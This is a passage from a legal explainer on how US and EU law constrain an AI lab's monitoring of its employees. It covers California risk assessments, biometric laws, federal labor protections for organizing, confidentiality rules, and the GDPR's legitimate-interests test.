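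That example fits a lab protecting its users' chat histories better than one protecting model weights, because weights are not ordinarily personal information. For weights, the lab has to rely on a second exception, which covers resisting "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions directed at the business." Stealing trade secrets is illegal, so a scan for copied weights or code should qualify. A scan to identify who has talked to a reporter about safety concerns is much harder to defend, since some of those conversations may be lawful. Under either exception, the scan must be necessary and proportionate.

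### Risk assessments since January 2026

Since January 1, 2026, companies subject to the Act have had to write a risk assessment, similar to the European impact assessment, before they start certain kinds of processing. Several of these kinds matter to an insider-risk program, and the security exceptions above do not exempt any of them.

One trigger is processing sensitive personal information. Employers are exempt only for a short list of purposes, such as payroll, benefits and checking that someone may legally work. Another trigger is using automated technology to make a significant decision about someone, such as a dismissal.

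Under the third trigger, a company needs an assessment if it uses automated processing to infer a person's performance, reliability, predispositions, behavior, location or movements, among other traits, from "systematic observation" of that person as an employee, contractor, student or applicant. An earlier draft's broader category, "extensive profiling", also covered profiling in public places and for behavioral advertising. The agency dropped those two parts but kept a trigger for workers, according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

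Systematic observation means "methodical and regular or continuous observation." Computer logs seem to fall within this broad definition. A company might argue otherwise because the examples in the regulations are mostly physical, such as video recording, location trackers and radio-frequency tags, but the list is only illustrative. *Is a CCPA Risk Assessment Required* (Lazzarotti, 2026) concludes that periodic screenshots, continuous application logging and keystroke capture may all qualify.

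Applied to the seven data streams, the triggers produce roughly these results.

| Data stream | Assessment needed in California? |
|---|---|
| Access logs for weights and code | Probably not, if the lab only stores and searches them |
| Alerts on files leaving devices | Probably not for file names and destinations, but yes if the software reads messages |
| Message metadata | Usually not, unless software uses it to infer traits or it reveals something sensitive, such as union membership |
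| Message content | Yes, on the cautious view that employees' messages are sensitive |
| Keystrokes and screen images | Yes in practice, because they capture passwords and private messages |
| Badge and biometric data | Yes for fingerprints and face templates, and for badge records if software uses them to track movements |
| Risk scores built from the rest | Yes, because they infer reliability or behavior from continuous observation |

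Suppose the lab's security team in San Francisco wants to capture the screens of every engineer who can open unreleased weights. Its assessment must first state a purpose. The regulations specifically reject "security purposes" as too generic, so the team would have to write something like "detecting engineers who photograph or retype unreleased model code." It must then identify the minimum data needed for that purpose, so it would have to consider whether capturing only the windows that display code would be enough.

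The assessment must also cover:

- how the lab will collect the images, how long it will keep them and roughly how many people they concern;
- what the lab has told those people, and which vendors will receive the data and why;
- the specific benefits, and the harms to privacy along with their causes;
- the safeguards, such as encryption or limits on who may view the images;
- whether the lab will go ahead, who supplied the information and who approved the decision.

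Employees whose jobs involve the processing, here the security team, must take part in the assessment. The lab may also consult the engineers it plans to watch, but it does not have to. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, but the lab weighs these itself and does not need outside approval of the result.

The company must complete an assessment before a new system starts processing data. A system that was already running before 2026 and is still in use needs one by December 31, 2027. The company must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Many employee complaints about the risks can count as a material change.

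By April 1, 2028, companies must report on the assessments they conducted in 2026 and 2027, and an executive must attest to them under penalty of perjury. This filing contains counts and categories but not the reasoning. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, including what a lab wrote about its own staff, and the company has 30 days to hand them over.

Security teams can cite the same regulations in favor of monitoring. The regulations require large data-handling businesses to undergo annual cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due on April 1, 2028 for companies with more than $100 million in revenue. Where applicable, the auditor must assess log monitoring, data loss prevention and tools that monitor the activity of authorized users. But the audits concern the protection of personal information, so they support monitoring access to customer records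 more clearly than access to model weights.

### Enforcement so far

In September 2025, the privacy agency issued its first decision on job applicants' rights, fining Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden stores, $1.35 million. The agency found that the company had not told California applicants about their privacy rights and how to use them. It also found that the company had shared personal information with other businesses without the required contractual protections, and had not given customers an effective way to opt out of the sale of their data.

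The case did not involve monitoring, and the fine covered customers' data as well as applicants'. It is still relevant to AI labs because it shows that notices to workers and applicants are enforceable, and that sending data to a vendor without the right contract is a violation even if the vendor does nothing harmful with it. The contract requirement applies directly to many monitoring products because they run on the vendor's own servers.

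In July 2023 the attorney general also wrote to large California employers asking how they were complying with the Act in handling employees' and applicants' data. Employees can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, so only the agency and the attorney general can enforce its rules on notice and proportionality.

### AB 1331 covers bathrooms

California's newest surveillance statute, AB 1331, is much narrower than its early drafts and restricts the use of surveillance tools only in workplace bathrooms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027, because the bill sets no other date. It defines a workplace surveillance tool as almost any system that collects data on employees by means other than a person's direct observation, so all seven streams could come from such a tool.

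Employers may not monitor employees there without a court order, and employees may leave surveillance tools outside when they go in. Employers may still record someone's entry and exit, and may require people to carry badges for identification or safety if the badges do not record audio or video or contain built-in AI. An employer does not violate the law when an employee chooses to take a work phone into the bathroom. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce it.

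The bill once covered far more, according to the series of digests in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026). Early versions would have barred monitoring in private, off-duty areas and required employers to disable surveillance tools during off-duty hours. Later versions covered employee-only areas and let workers leave the tools behind when off duty. Amendments also removed a proposed right for employees to sue. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and industry and local government groups opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)*.

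Some descriptions of AB 1331 are out of date. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) reproduces the final text, but the summary above it still mentions locker rooms, break rooms and off-duty hours. An older California law, Labor Code section 435, prohibits audio and video recording in locker rooms and changing rooms, but AB 1331 adds no rules about them.

The off-duty provisions would have mattered most to AI companies, whose staff often carry phones with company software at all hours. As enacted, AB 1331 does not restrict that software. It also exempts some national security, defense and aerospace work, but only where a federal law, regulation or binding contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary. A separate law, AB 1883, restricts certain kinds of surveillance tools (CalMatters, 2026).

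In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override state statutes by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Because it targets AI regulation, it threatens state rules on automated decisions more than ordinary notice laws.

### A fingerprint reader on a server-room door

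Illinois has the strictest biometric law for employers, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The seven-office lab has no Illinois office, but suppose it leases a data center near Chicago and puts a fingerprint reader on the server-room door.

Before scanning anyone's finger, the lab must tell the person in writing that it is collecting and storing a fingerprint, why, and for how long. It must then get a written release, which can be signed electronically, and it may make signing a condition of employment. The lab needs a publicly available policy on retention and destruction. Under the Act, it must destroy the data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. For this door, the purpose ends when an engineer no longer needs to enter the room.

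The Act has no exception for security. It also covers information derived from a fingerprint and used to identify someone, so storing a mathematical template instead of an image does not exempt the lab.

Unlike California's privacy act, the Illinois law lets individuals sue over the collection itself. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if greater. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they need not show any harm beyond the violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), where restaurant employees scanned their fingerprints to use company computers, the court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion.

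The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects their fingerprint by the same method. If 100 engineers each open the door four times a day for 250 working days, they make 100,000 scans. At $1,000 each, those scans would previously have exposed the lab to $100 million in damages. The lab's exposure is now $100,000, or $500,000 if it acted recklessly. Sending the fingerprints to an outside vendor without consent is a separate violation and can add a second recovery for each person.

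The lab could reduce its legal risk by never holding the fingerprints. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over fingerprint and face recognition on Apple's devices because the data stayed on devices that users controlled. The same reasoning might protect the lab if its doors opened when engineers unlocked a credential on their own phones, although the case did not concern employers.

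Other states have less strict rules on using biometrics to control access to secure areas. Texas requires notice and consent, and it presumes that an employer's security purpose ends when the person leaves the job. Only the state attorney general can sue, but penalties reach $25,000 per violation. Colorado's biometric rules for employers took effect in July 2025. They let employers require workers to consent to biometric collection for controlling access to secure locations, but not for tracking where employees are.

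To use a fingerprint reader in San Francisco, the lab must give notice at collection and complete a risk assessment. In New York, an older law, Labor Law section 201-a, generally prohibits employers from requiring fingerprints as a condition of getting or keeping a job. The state labor department has interpreted the law to allow voluntary fingerprinting, so the lab's New York office would need to offer anyone who declines another way in, such as a badge and a PIN.

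## Union activity and discussion of working conditions in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. This is known as protected concerted activity. A company that interferes with it through monitoring can break federal law even if it has a signed monitoring policy, gave proper notice and completed a risk assessment.

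### Who the Act protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain collectively and to engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection." Section 8(a)(1) prohibits employers from interfering with, restraining or coercing employees who use those rights. The Act protects two engineers who compare salaries on Slack, or one who gathers signatures for a petition against screen capture, but generally not an engineer who complains only about their own bonus.

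Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects activity only if it concerns the employees' interests as employees, but staff at AI companies also protest about the technology itself. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), nursing home employees had called a state hotline about excessive heat. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) held that the Act did not protect the call because they had made it out of concern for the residents rather than their own working conditions. By that reasoning, Section 7 may not protect a petition to delay a dangerous model, but it does protect a petition about the hours staff are working to finish the model.

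Employees can file a charge under Section 8(a)(1) with one of the NLRB's regional offices, normally within six months, but they cannot sue under it. The agency's general counsel decides whether to prosecute. If so, an administrative law judge hears the case, the Board reviews the decision, and either side can then go to a federal appeals court. The Board can order a company to reinstate someone with back pay or to withdraw a rule, but it cannot impose fines.

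Congress excluded supervisors from the National Labor Relations Act in 1947 because it believed employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who direct their staff. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such steps. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) that the Act also excludes managers, meaning people who make and carry out company policy.

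A senior title does not by itself make a researcher a supervisor or manager. A team lead who hires people and sets their bonuses is a supervisor, but a staff scientist who chooses how to train a model and has no such power over colleagues probably isn't. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court treated professors as managers because they effectively ran the university's academic affairs. It distinguished them from professionals who exercise judgment only within the projects their employer assigns, and noted that the National Labor Relations Board had counted engineers who lead project teams as employees. A chief scientist who decides which models the company releases looks more like the *Yeshiva* professors.

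Disciplining a supervisor for signing a petition usually does not violate the National Labor Relations Act, but a lab may not fire a supervisor for refusing to spy unlawfully on the staff.

### Watching employees organize

An employer may watch what employees do openly on its premises, but it needs a stronger reason to record them, because a recording suggests that the company may use it later. In *National Steel & Shipbuilding Co. v. NLRB* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Board's finding that a San Diego shipyard had unlawfully videotaped union rallies outside its gates. The shipyard defended the taping as a security measure, but it needed a reasonable, objective basis for expecting misconduct, and a general worry was not enough.

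For email and chat, the Board has looked at whether the employer's monitoring was out of the ordinary. In *Purple Communications* (2014), the Board said that an employer may monitor its email system as usual but may not increase monitoring during an organizing campaign or target union activists. The Board has since overturned the decision's main holding, which gave employees a right to organize over company email, but the distinction between ordinary and targeted monitoring comes from older cases.

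Data loss prevention software that has applied the same rules to everyone for two years carries fairly little legal risk, but adding "union" or "petition" to its search terms is risky. Risk scores are harder to judge because a model trained to detect unusual contact between teams may flag an organizing drive without anyone intending it. California lawmakers considered and dropped a ban on using software to infer protected activity, but a lab that acts on such a flag may still violate the National Labor Relations Act.

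Companies have more freedom to restrict how staff use their systems. On October 28, 2026 (the date in the NLRB's *Tesla, Inc* docket), the Board ruled for Tesla over a rule on the use of company technology at a New York plant where employees were organizing. It applied a 2019 ruling, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. That ruling is apparently *Caesars Entertainment*, which held that employees generally have no right to use their employer's email for organizing. So a lab may limit Slack to business use, but it may not enforce that rule only against people who discuss unions.

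An employer can also break the law by giving employees the impression that it is watching their union activity, even if it is not. In *Flexsteel Industries* (1993), a manager told an employee about hearing rumors of the employee's union activity. The Board found a violation because an employee would reasonably assume from the remark that the company was keeping track of who supported the union. The employee did not have to show that any spying took place or that the activity was secret.

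An analyst who tells an engineer "we know about your pay spreadsheet" creates the same problem. The remark would be less risky if a colleague had voluntarily told the company about the spreadsheet and the analyst said so. Without that explanation, the engineer will naturally suspect the monitoring software.

### Confidentiality and anti-leak rules

A written rule can be unlawful even if the company has never enforced it, because employees may stay silent to avoid breaking it. The Board has changed its test for such rules several times. Under *Lutheran Heritage* (2004), the Board mainly considered whether employees would reasonably read a rule as prohibiting protected activity. *Boeing* (2017) gave more weight to employers' reasons and led the Board to treat whole categories of rules as lawful regardless of their wording.

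The Board overruled *Boeing* in NLRB's *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023), a case about a company's rules on personal conduct, conflicts of interest and the confidentiality of harassment complaints. The test has two steps:

1. The general counsel must show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their Section 7 rights. The Board reads the rule as an employee would who depends on the job and is thinking of taking part in protected activity. If that employee could reasonably read it as a threat, the rule is presumptively unlawful, even if a harmless reading is also reasonable. The employer's intent is irrelevant.
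2. The employer can rebut the presumption by proving that the rule advances a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not do so.

The test applies only to rules that look neutral. Under older cases, a rule is unlawful if it expressly restricts protected activity or if the employer adopted it in response to such activity. The NLRB (2026) summarized an August default judgment against Smoothie King that found a ban on discussing pay unlawful.

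Protecting model weights is plainly a legitimate and substantial interest, so most disputes over a lab's policy would be about whether the lab had written it narrowly enough. The same issue arose in *Cintas Corp. v. NLRB* (2007), which the Board cited in *Stericycle*. Cintas, a uniform supplier, had a confidentiality rule broad enough to cover information about its own employees. The appeals court agreed with the Board that a narrower rule would have protected the company's secrets just as well.

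| Clause in a lab's policy | Likely result under *Stericycle* |
|---|---|
| Do not disclose model weights, source code or unreleased research results | Lawful, because it names technical secrets and leaves working conditions alone |
| Do not disclose any nonpublic information about the company | Unlawful, because it could cover pay, layoffs and monitoring, and a narrower rule is easy to write |
| Do not talk to reporters | Probably unlawful; the lab could instead bar staff from speaking on its behalf without approval |
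| Report any colleague you suspect of leaking | Depends on what "leaking" means elsewhere in the policy |
| Keep security investigations confidential | Defensible if it covers only open investigations and the lab can explain why secrecy is necessary |

A closing sentence that preserves "all rights under federal labor law" does little to fix a broad clause in the policy, because few engineers know what those rights are. Stating that staff may discuss pay, hours and monitoring, including with reporters, would help much more.

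The Board may overturn *Stericycle*. In an August 26, 2026 memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed the precedents she wants the Board to reconsider. She reported arguing in a case against Honeywell that the Board should overturn *Stericycle*, but told regional offices to keep applying existing law. By tradition, the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent. Republicans gained a 3-1 majority in August, and Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* predicts that reversals will come case by case over the following 12 to 24 months.

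On September 23 the new majority changed the test for disciplining employees who misbehave during protected activity, relying mostly on procedural grounds, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*. It does not appear to have overturned *Stericycle* yet. If the Board returns to the *Boeing* approach, the lab's clause on investigations would probably become safe, because the Board used to treat such rules as lawful to maintain. Even under *Boeing*, an employer could not forbid staff to discuss pay.

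Enforcement has already weakened. In February 2026, Carey told regional offices that pursuing unenforced rules that had harmed no one was "not an efficient use" of the agency's resources, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026). The agency is therefore unlikely to prosecute a lab merely for having a vague policy, but it has more reason to act if the lab fires someone under it.

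Carey also wants the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* (2023), which restricts severance agreements that require employees to give up their Section 7 rights. That decision matters to AI companies because they have used such terms. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company.

### The 2022 memo on electronic monitoring

Most surveillance cases concern a particular act, such as filming a rally. Jennifer Abruzzo, an earlier general counsel, wanted the Board to consider the combined effect of everything an employer monitors. In *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022), she warned that "omnipresent surveillance" could interfere with Section 7 rights. Constant monitoring can leave employees with no private place to talk at work.

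The memo, GC 23-02, proposed that an employer should be presumed to violate the Act if its monitoring and management practices, viewed as a whole, would tend to prevent a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity. The employer could respond that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, which the Board would then weigh against employees' rights. Even if that need outweighed those rights, the employer would have to tell employees what technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances required secrecy.

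The memo's words "as a whole" would have mattered most for a lab collecting all seven data streams. The lab could probably justify access logs or badge records individually, but under the memo it would also have had to justify the combination and explain its risk scores to the people it scored.

A general counsel's memo guides prosecutors but does not bind the Board, and no Board decision appears to have adopted the presumption. Acting general counsel William Cowen rescinded the memo in February 2025, along with many other Abruzzo memos, according to Taft's *NLRB Inches Closer to Full Strength*. Carey has kept Cowen's guidance in effect, according to CDF Labor Law's *NLRB Shifts Focus to Efficient Case Handling*. The older rules on targeted monitoring and the impression of surveillance still apply because they come from Board decisions, which the withdrawal did not affect.

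### Bargaining over cameras and software

Where employees have a recognized union, the employer must usually bargain before introducing new monitoring. The main decision is *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997). An employee at one of the company's plants found a hidden camera in a restroom air vent, and the union learned that the company had secretly installed others. Colgate argued that it needed the cameras to investigate theft and misconduct and that bargaining would defeat their purpose. The Board held that hidden cameras are a mandatory subject of bargaining, much like drug tests and lie detectors, because they can affect whether someone keeps their job. It also found that installing them was not a basic business decision that an employer may make alone.

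A company can bargain with a union over cameras without revealing where every camera is. The two sides can negotiate general rules, such as which areas are off limits, what justifies installing a camera and how the company may use the recordings.

*Brewers and Maltsters, Local 6 v. NLRB* (2005) shows that workers disciplined because of hidden cameras may get no remedy, even when their employer broke the law by installing the cameras. Anheuser-Busch hid cameras in a rooftop area where it suspected employees of using drugs, and it disciplined 16 of them. The appeals court agreed that the company should have bargained with the union before installing the cameras. It sent the case back for the Board to explain why the workers should get no remedy, and in 2007 the Board again refused to undo the discipline. The Act bars the Board from reinstating people whom an employer dismissed for cause, and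 the majority found that these workers' own misconduct was the cause.

The reasoning in these cases would extend to keystroke logging or risk scores that can lead to discipline. But few engineers at US AI companies have a recognized union, and employers have no duty to bargain without one. A petition signed by most of the staff does not create that duty by itself. In some other countries, employees can elect a works council with a say over monitoring.

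The duty to bargain could also shrink. Carey wants the Board to revive an earlier standard for deciding when a union has waived its right to bargain, which would make it easier for a company to rely on general language in an existing contract. She also plans to challenge two 2023 decisions that limit an employer's ability to justify changes by citing its past practice.

### Disputes at Google and Apple

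The best-known case about data security rules and organizing arose at Google. In November 2019 the company fired four employees, accusing them of searching for and sharing material unrelated to their jobs, including colleagues' calendars. Several had protested against Google's work with US immigration agencies or its hiring of a consultancy known for opposing unions. Google soon fired a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser notice that appeared when colleagues visited the consultancy's website and told them about their right to organize.

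In December 2020 the agency issued a complaint over the firing of Spiers and of Laurence Berland, one of the original four, and it later added the other three. It also accused Google of interrogating employees and unlawfully monitoring them, including by viewing a slide presentation employees had made to support a union drive. Google replied that the workers had seriously breached its security policies. The two sides settled privately in 2022, so no judge decided whether the firings were a security measure or retaliation.

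Google had settled an earlier case in 2019 by posting a notice that employees were free to discuss pay and working conditions, including with the press. That autumn, employees accused the company of building a browser tool to spot organizing, because the tool flagged calendar events with more than 100 guests. Google said the tool only reminded people to avoid unnecessary invitations and collected no personally identifiable information. The dispute does not seem to have led to a ruling on the tool.

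In September 2021, after a news site reported on an Apple staff meeting, chief executive Tim Cook emailed employees that people who leak confidential information "do not belong here" and that Apple was trying to identify them. Ashley Gjøvik, a former engineering manager, filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, arguing that the email and Apple's confidentiality rules discouraged staff from discussing their working conditions. Agency officials found merit in the claims in January 2023. In the autumn of 2024, the agency issued two complaints, the first over Apple's confidentiality and other rules and the second over its restrictions on Slack. The second also accused Apple of giving workers the impression that it was watching their social media.

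Apple denied wrongdoing. It reportedly settled part of the dispute in April 2025 by agreeing to revise or clarify some of its rules. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the agency was dropping many of its remaining claims, including the one about Cook's email. The finding of merit therefore never led to a Board ruling, and it remains unclear whether a chief executive may lawfully threaten "leakers" in an email to staff without saying which information is secret.

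### California's protections for workers' speech

California gives employees further rights that do not depend on the Board's politics. Under Labor Code section 232, employers may not forbid employees to disclose their wages or punish them for doing so. Section 232.5 does the same for information about working conditions, though it does not permit employees to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information. Unlike the federal Act, neither section excludes supervisors and managers, so a research director in San Francisco can rely on them. In *Grant-Burton v. Covenant Care* (2002), a California appeals court allowed a marketing director to sue over being fired after discussing bonuses with colleagues.

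Under sections 1101 and 1102 of the California Labor Code, an employer may not adopt a rule that prevents employees from taking part in politics, or use the threat of dismissal to control their political activity. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court read "political activity" to include campaigning for a cause as well as for a candidate. The sections could therefore protect some employees whom the National Labor Relations Act may not. An engineer who campaigns for a law to limit dangerous AI models may not be acting over working conditions, but is very likely engaged in politics.

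In *Doe v. Google*, current and former workers used these sections to challenge Google's leak rules. They claimed that its confidentiality policies were so broad that they prevented staff from discussing their pay, their conditions or possible lawbreaking. They also challenged a program that encouraged employees to report suspected leakers. Google argued that only the NLRB could hear such claims. A California appeals court disagreed in 2020 and let the case go ahead, and Google later agreed to pay $27 million to settle it. By comparison, the NLRB usually orders an employer with an unlawful policy to withdraw it and post a notice.

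### A leak search that finds a petition

Suppose a news site reports the secret launch date of the lab's next model and adds that staff are working 80-hour weeks to meet it. The security team in San Francisco searches Slack and shared documents for phrases from the article. One result is a petition with 60 names that mentions the launch date and asks management to postpone it and hire more people. Employees at Meta have written a similar petition, against their company's tracking program.

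The lab has a good argument for opening the document. It was investigating a real leak, on its own systems, with the same kind of search it would use after any leak, and it could not have known what the search would find. It can also argue that the petition is evidence, since everyone who read it knew the launch date. If the security team had to ignore any document about working conditions, a leaker could hide a secret by putting it in a petition.

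The workers would reply that the petition matched because the article was partly about their hours, which they are free to discuss with a reporter. The lab now has a list of the people who want to change its working conditions, and employees who learn that signing a petition can make them suspects may not sign another. The security team could also have started with the logs showing who had opened the launch schedule, which would have been less intrusive.

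The lab's argument justifies the search much better than it justifies using the names. Opening the document was probably lawful if the search was routine. Questioning all 60 signers, or adding the petition to their risk scores, would focus the investigation on protected activity. That would be hard to defend when the access logs could identify a smaller group. The petition is clearly protected. In June 2026 the Board found that a Postal Service rule against collecting petition signatures was unlawful, according to a summary by the NLRB (2026).

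Having the names of employees who signed a petition also creates a legal risk for the lab if it later fires one of them. The National Labor Relations Board asks whether the employee engaged in protected activity, whether the employer knew about it and whether the employer was hostile to it, as Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* explains. If the answer to all three is yes, the employer must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. If an analyst forwarded the petition to the human resources department, the fired employee's lawyer can use that as evidence that the employer knew.

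The analyst should therefore stop reading once it is clear that the document is a petition, record why the search found it, and pass it to a lawyer who has no role in discipline. Managers should not receive the signers' names or hint that they know about the petition. The investigation can continue with the access logs, and signing the petition does not make an employee immune if those logs independently implicate them.

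An AI lab may discipline an engineer who told a reporter a launch date, if it would treat any other leaker the same way. It may not punish an engineer who disclosed only that employees work 80-hour weeks, and California also protects a manager who discloses this. Whistleblower laws may protect someone who reported a safety risk or a violation of law.

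## European data protection law: when monitoring is justified

US law mostly lets a company monitor its own systems unless a specific rule forbids it. The GDPR instead forbids a company from processing personal data unless it has a legal basis, and the company must be able to show that it follows the regulation's other rules. "Processing" covers almost anything a company does with data, including storing it.

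Suppose the seven-office lab wants to run a scanner in Dublin. The scanner would read every Slack message and email, compare the text with the lab's secret documents, and alert an analyst when it finds a match.

### Choosing a legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases. The lab can rule out protecting someone's life and performing a public task, which leaves consent, contract, legal obligation and legitimate interests.

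Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. Fisher Phillips' *Private Eyes Are Watching You*, a set of slides for company lawyers, describes employee consent as rarely valid for this reason. Employees may also withdraw consent at any time. The lab could not honestly offer that choice, because a scanner that any engineer could switch off would be useless against a thief. An American security team is likely to think of consent first, because a signed policy carries so much weight under US wiretap law. In Dublin, a signed policy helps to prove that the lab told its staff about the scanner, but it does not authorize the scanning.

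The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the employee, such as using bank details to pay a salary. It does not cover reading an engineer's messages, because the lab can employ the engineer without doing so.

A lab with US government work also cannot rely on legal obligation, even though the federal rule for cleared contractors requires an insider threat program. Under Article 6(3), quoted in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state. A US regulation is neither, and a contract with a US agency is not a law. The contract can still serve as evidence that the lab has a real security need.

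EU law provides only a little more support for monitoring. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A lab could argue that it must log access to model weights to comply, but the Act does not mention reading staff messages.

That leaves legitimate interests, the basis that lets an employer process data if its need outweighs the employee's rights.

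### The legitimate-interests test

The test has three steps, and the scanner must pass all of them.

The lab first has to identify a lawful interest, and protecting trade secrets easily qualifies. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the EU court has accepted that even a purely economic interest can be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. But the interest must be real when the lab processes the data, so the lab should write down the leaks it has suffered or the attempts it knows about, rather than refer to insider threats in general.

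The second step is necessity, which the lab would struggle to show for the scanner. The lab must ask whether something less intrusive would protect its secrets about as well. It could limit who may open the documents, block uploads to personal accounts, or scan only messages addressed to outsiders. Two Dublin engineers who both have access to a secret document do not leak it by discussing it in a private chat, so scanning that chat adds little security while intruding on them.

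In the third step, the lab weighs its interest against the employees' rights. It has to consider how intrusive the scanner is, whether staff would reasonably expect it, and what could happen to them as a result. The scanner's design can change the outcome. One that shows the analyst only the matching passage, and records each time the analyst opens a message, is easier to defend than one that gives the security team a searchable copy of everyone's mail.

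Even if monitoring passes the test, each employee has a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation. For example, an engineer might object because they are being treated for an illness and discuss it by email. The lab must then stop scanning that engineer's messages unless it can show compelling reasons that override the objection, or needs the data for a legal claim.

### Purpose, minimization, notice and retention

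The lab must state a specific purpose before it starts monitoring. If that purpose is to detect secret documents leaving the company, the lab cannot later use the same scans to see who complains about a manager or answers email slowly. It may reuse the data only for a compatible purpose, unless it has consent or a law permits the new use.

Under the principle of data minimization, the lab may process only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. For the Dublin scanner, this probably means checking outgoing messages against a list of protected documents. An open-ended search for "suspicious" language would collect far more data and be harder to connect to the stated purpose.

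The lab must give employees a much fuller notice than New York's one-sentence warning. The notice must identify the company responsible, the purposes of the monitoring, the legal basis and the interest the lab relies on. It must also cover who receives the data, whether the data leaves Europe, how long the lab keeps it and what rights employees have. The lab does not have to publish its list of search terms, which would tell a leaker what to avoid.

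The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the lab has to justify its own. If a message matches nothing the scanner looks for, the lab has no reason to keep a copy. National authorities have recommended more specific periods for logs, which vary widely by type of log. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, recommended in 2021 that organizations normally keep records of access to their systems for six months to a year. In 2024, the Italian authority advised employers to keep the technical metadata of staff email for about 21 days, after its first figure of seven days drew objections.

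Italy's stricter limit rests partly on its own labor law, which can require an agreement with worker representatives or approval from the labor inspectorate for longer retention. It therefore does not bind a lab in Dublin. Email metadata can also reveal more about an employee than an access log does. It can show that an engineer writes to a union official every Thursday, while an access log records that the engineer opened a file of model weights.

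### The impact assessment

A company must write an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Joint guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, adopted in 2017, gives the systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of such processing, so the Dublin scanner clearly needs an assessment.

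The assessment must describe the scanner, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to employees and set out measures to reduce them. Like California's version, it is the company's own document, but it differs in two important ways. First, the lab must, where appropriate, seek the views of employees or their representatives, which is optional in California. Second, if the risk is still high after the safeguards, the lab must consult the data protection authority before it switches the scanner on. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that period by six weeks, and can prohibit the processing.

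### Health, union and criminal-offence data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including data revealing health, trade union membership, political opinions or religion, and biometric data used to identify someone. To process such data, the lab needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. The exceptions include explicit consent, duties and rights under employment law, and legal claims, but not legitimate interests.

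This is a serious problem for any tool that collects messages in bulk, because people tell colleagues about illnesses, pregnancies and union meetings. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if it contains only one sensitive item. Applied literally, this would make it hard to run an email server, and authorities have not applied it that strictly. The ruling still gives an employee a strong argument against a scanner that stores everything. The lab's best answer is to exclude certain accounts, such as those of the company doctor and union representatives, and to delete messages the scanner does not flag.

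Article 10 sets a separate rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company may process such data only if EU or national law authorizes the processing and provides safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 authorizes it in some situations, including for legal claims. It is less clear when an internal suspicion becomes data about an offence. A log entry showing a large download probably doesn't qualify, but a file headed "trade secret theft" with an engineer's name on it may well do so. The security team should therefore not label people as criminals in its alert system.

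### Bărbulescu and the reading of messages

The GDPR's balancing test leaves a lot to judgment. The most detailed guidance on applying it to staff messages comes from *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. This court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, not the GDPR. All five European countries in the seven-office example are parties to the Convention, and its Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. Article 8 binds governments rather than companies, so the court had to decide whether Romania's courts had properly protected an employee.

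Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest who set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company's rules banned all personal use of its computers but did not mention that it might monitor messages. In July 2007 the company circulated a notice that it had fired one of his colleagues for personal use of the internet and other offences, and that it would watch for misconduct. Around the same time, it recorded his messages for about nine days.

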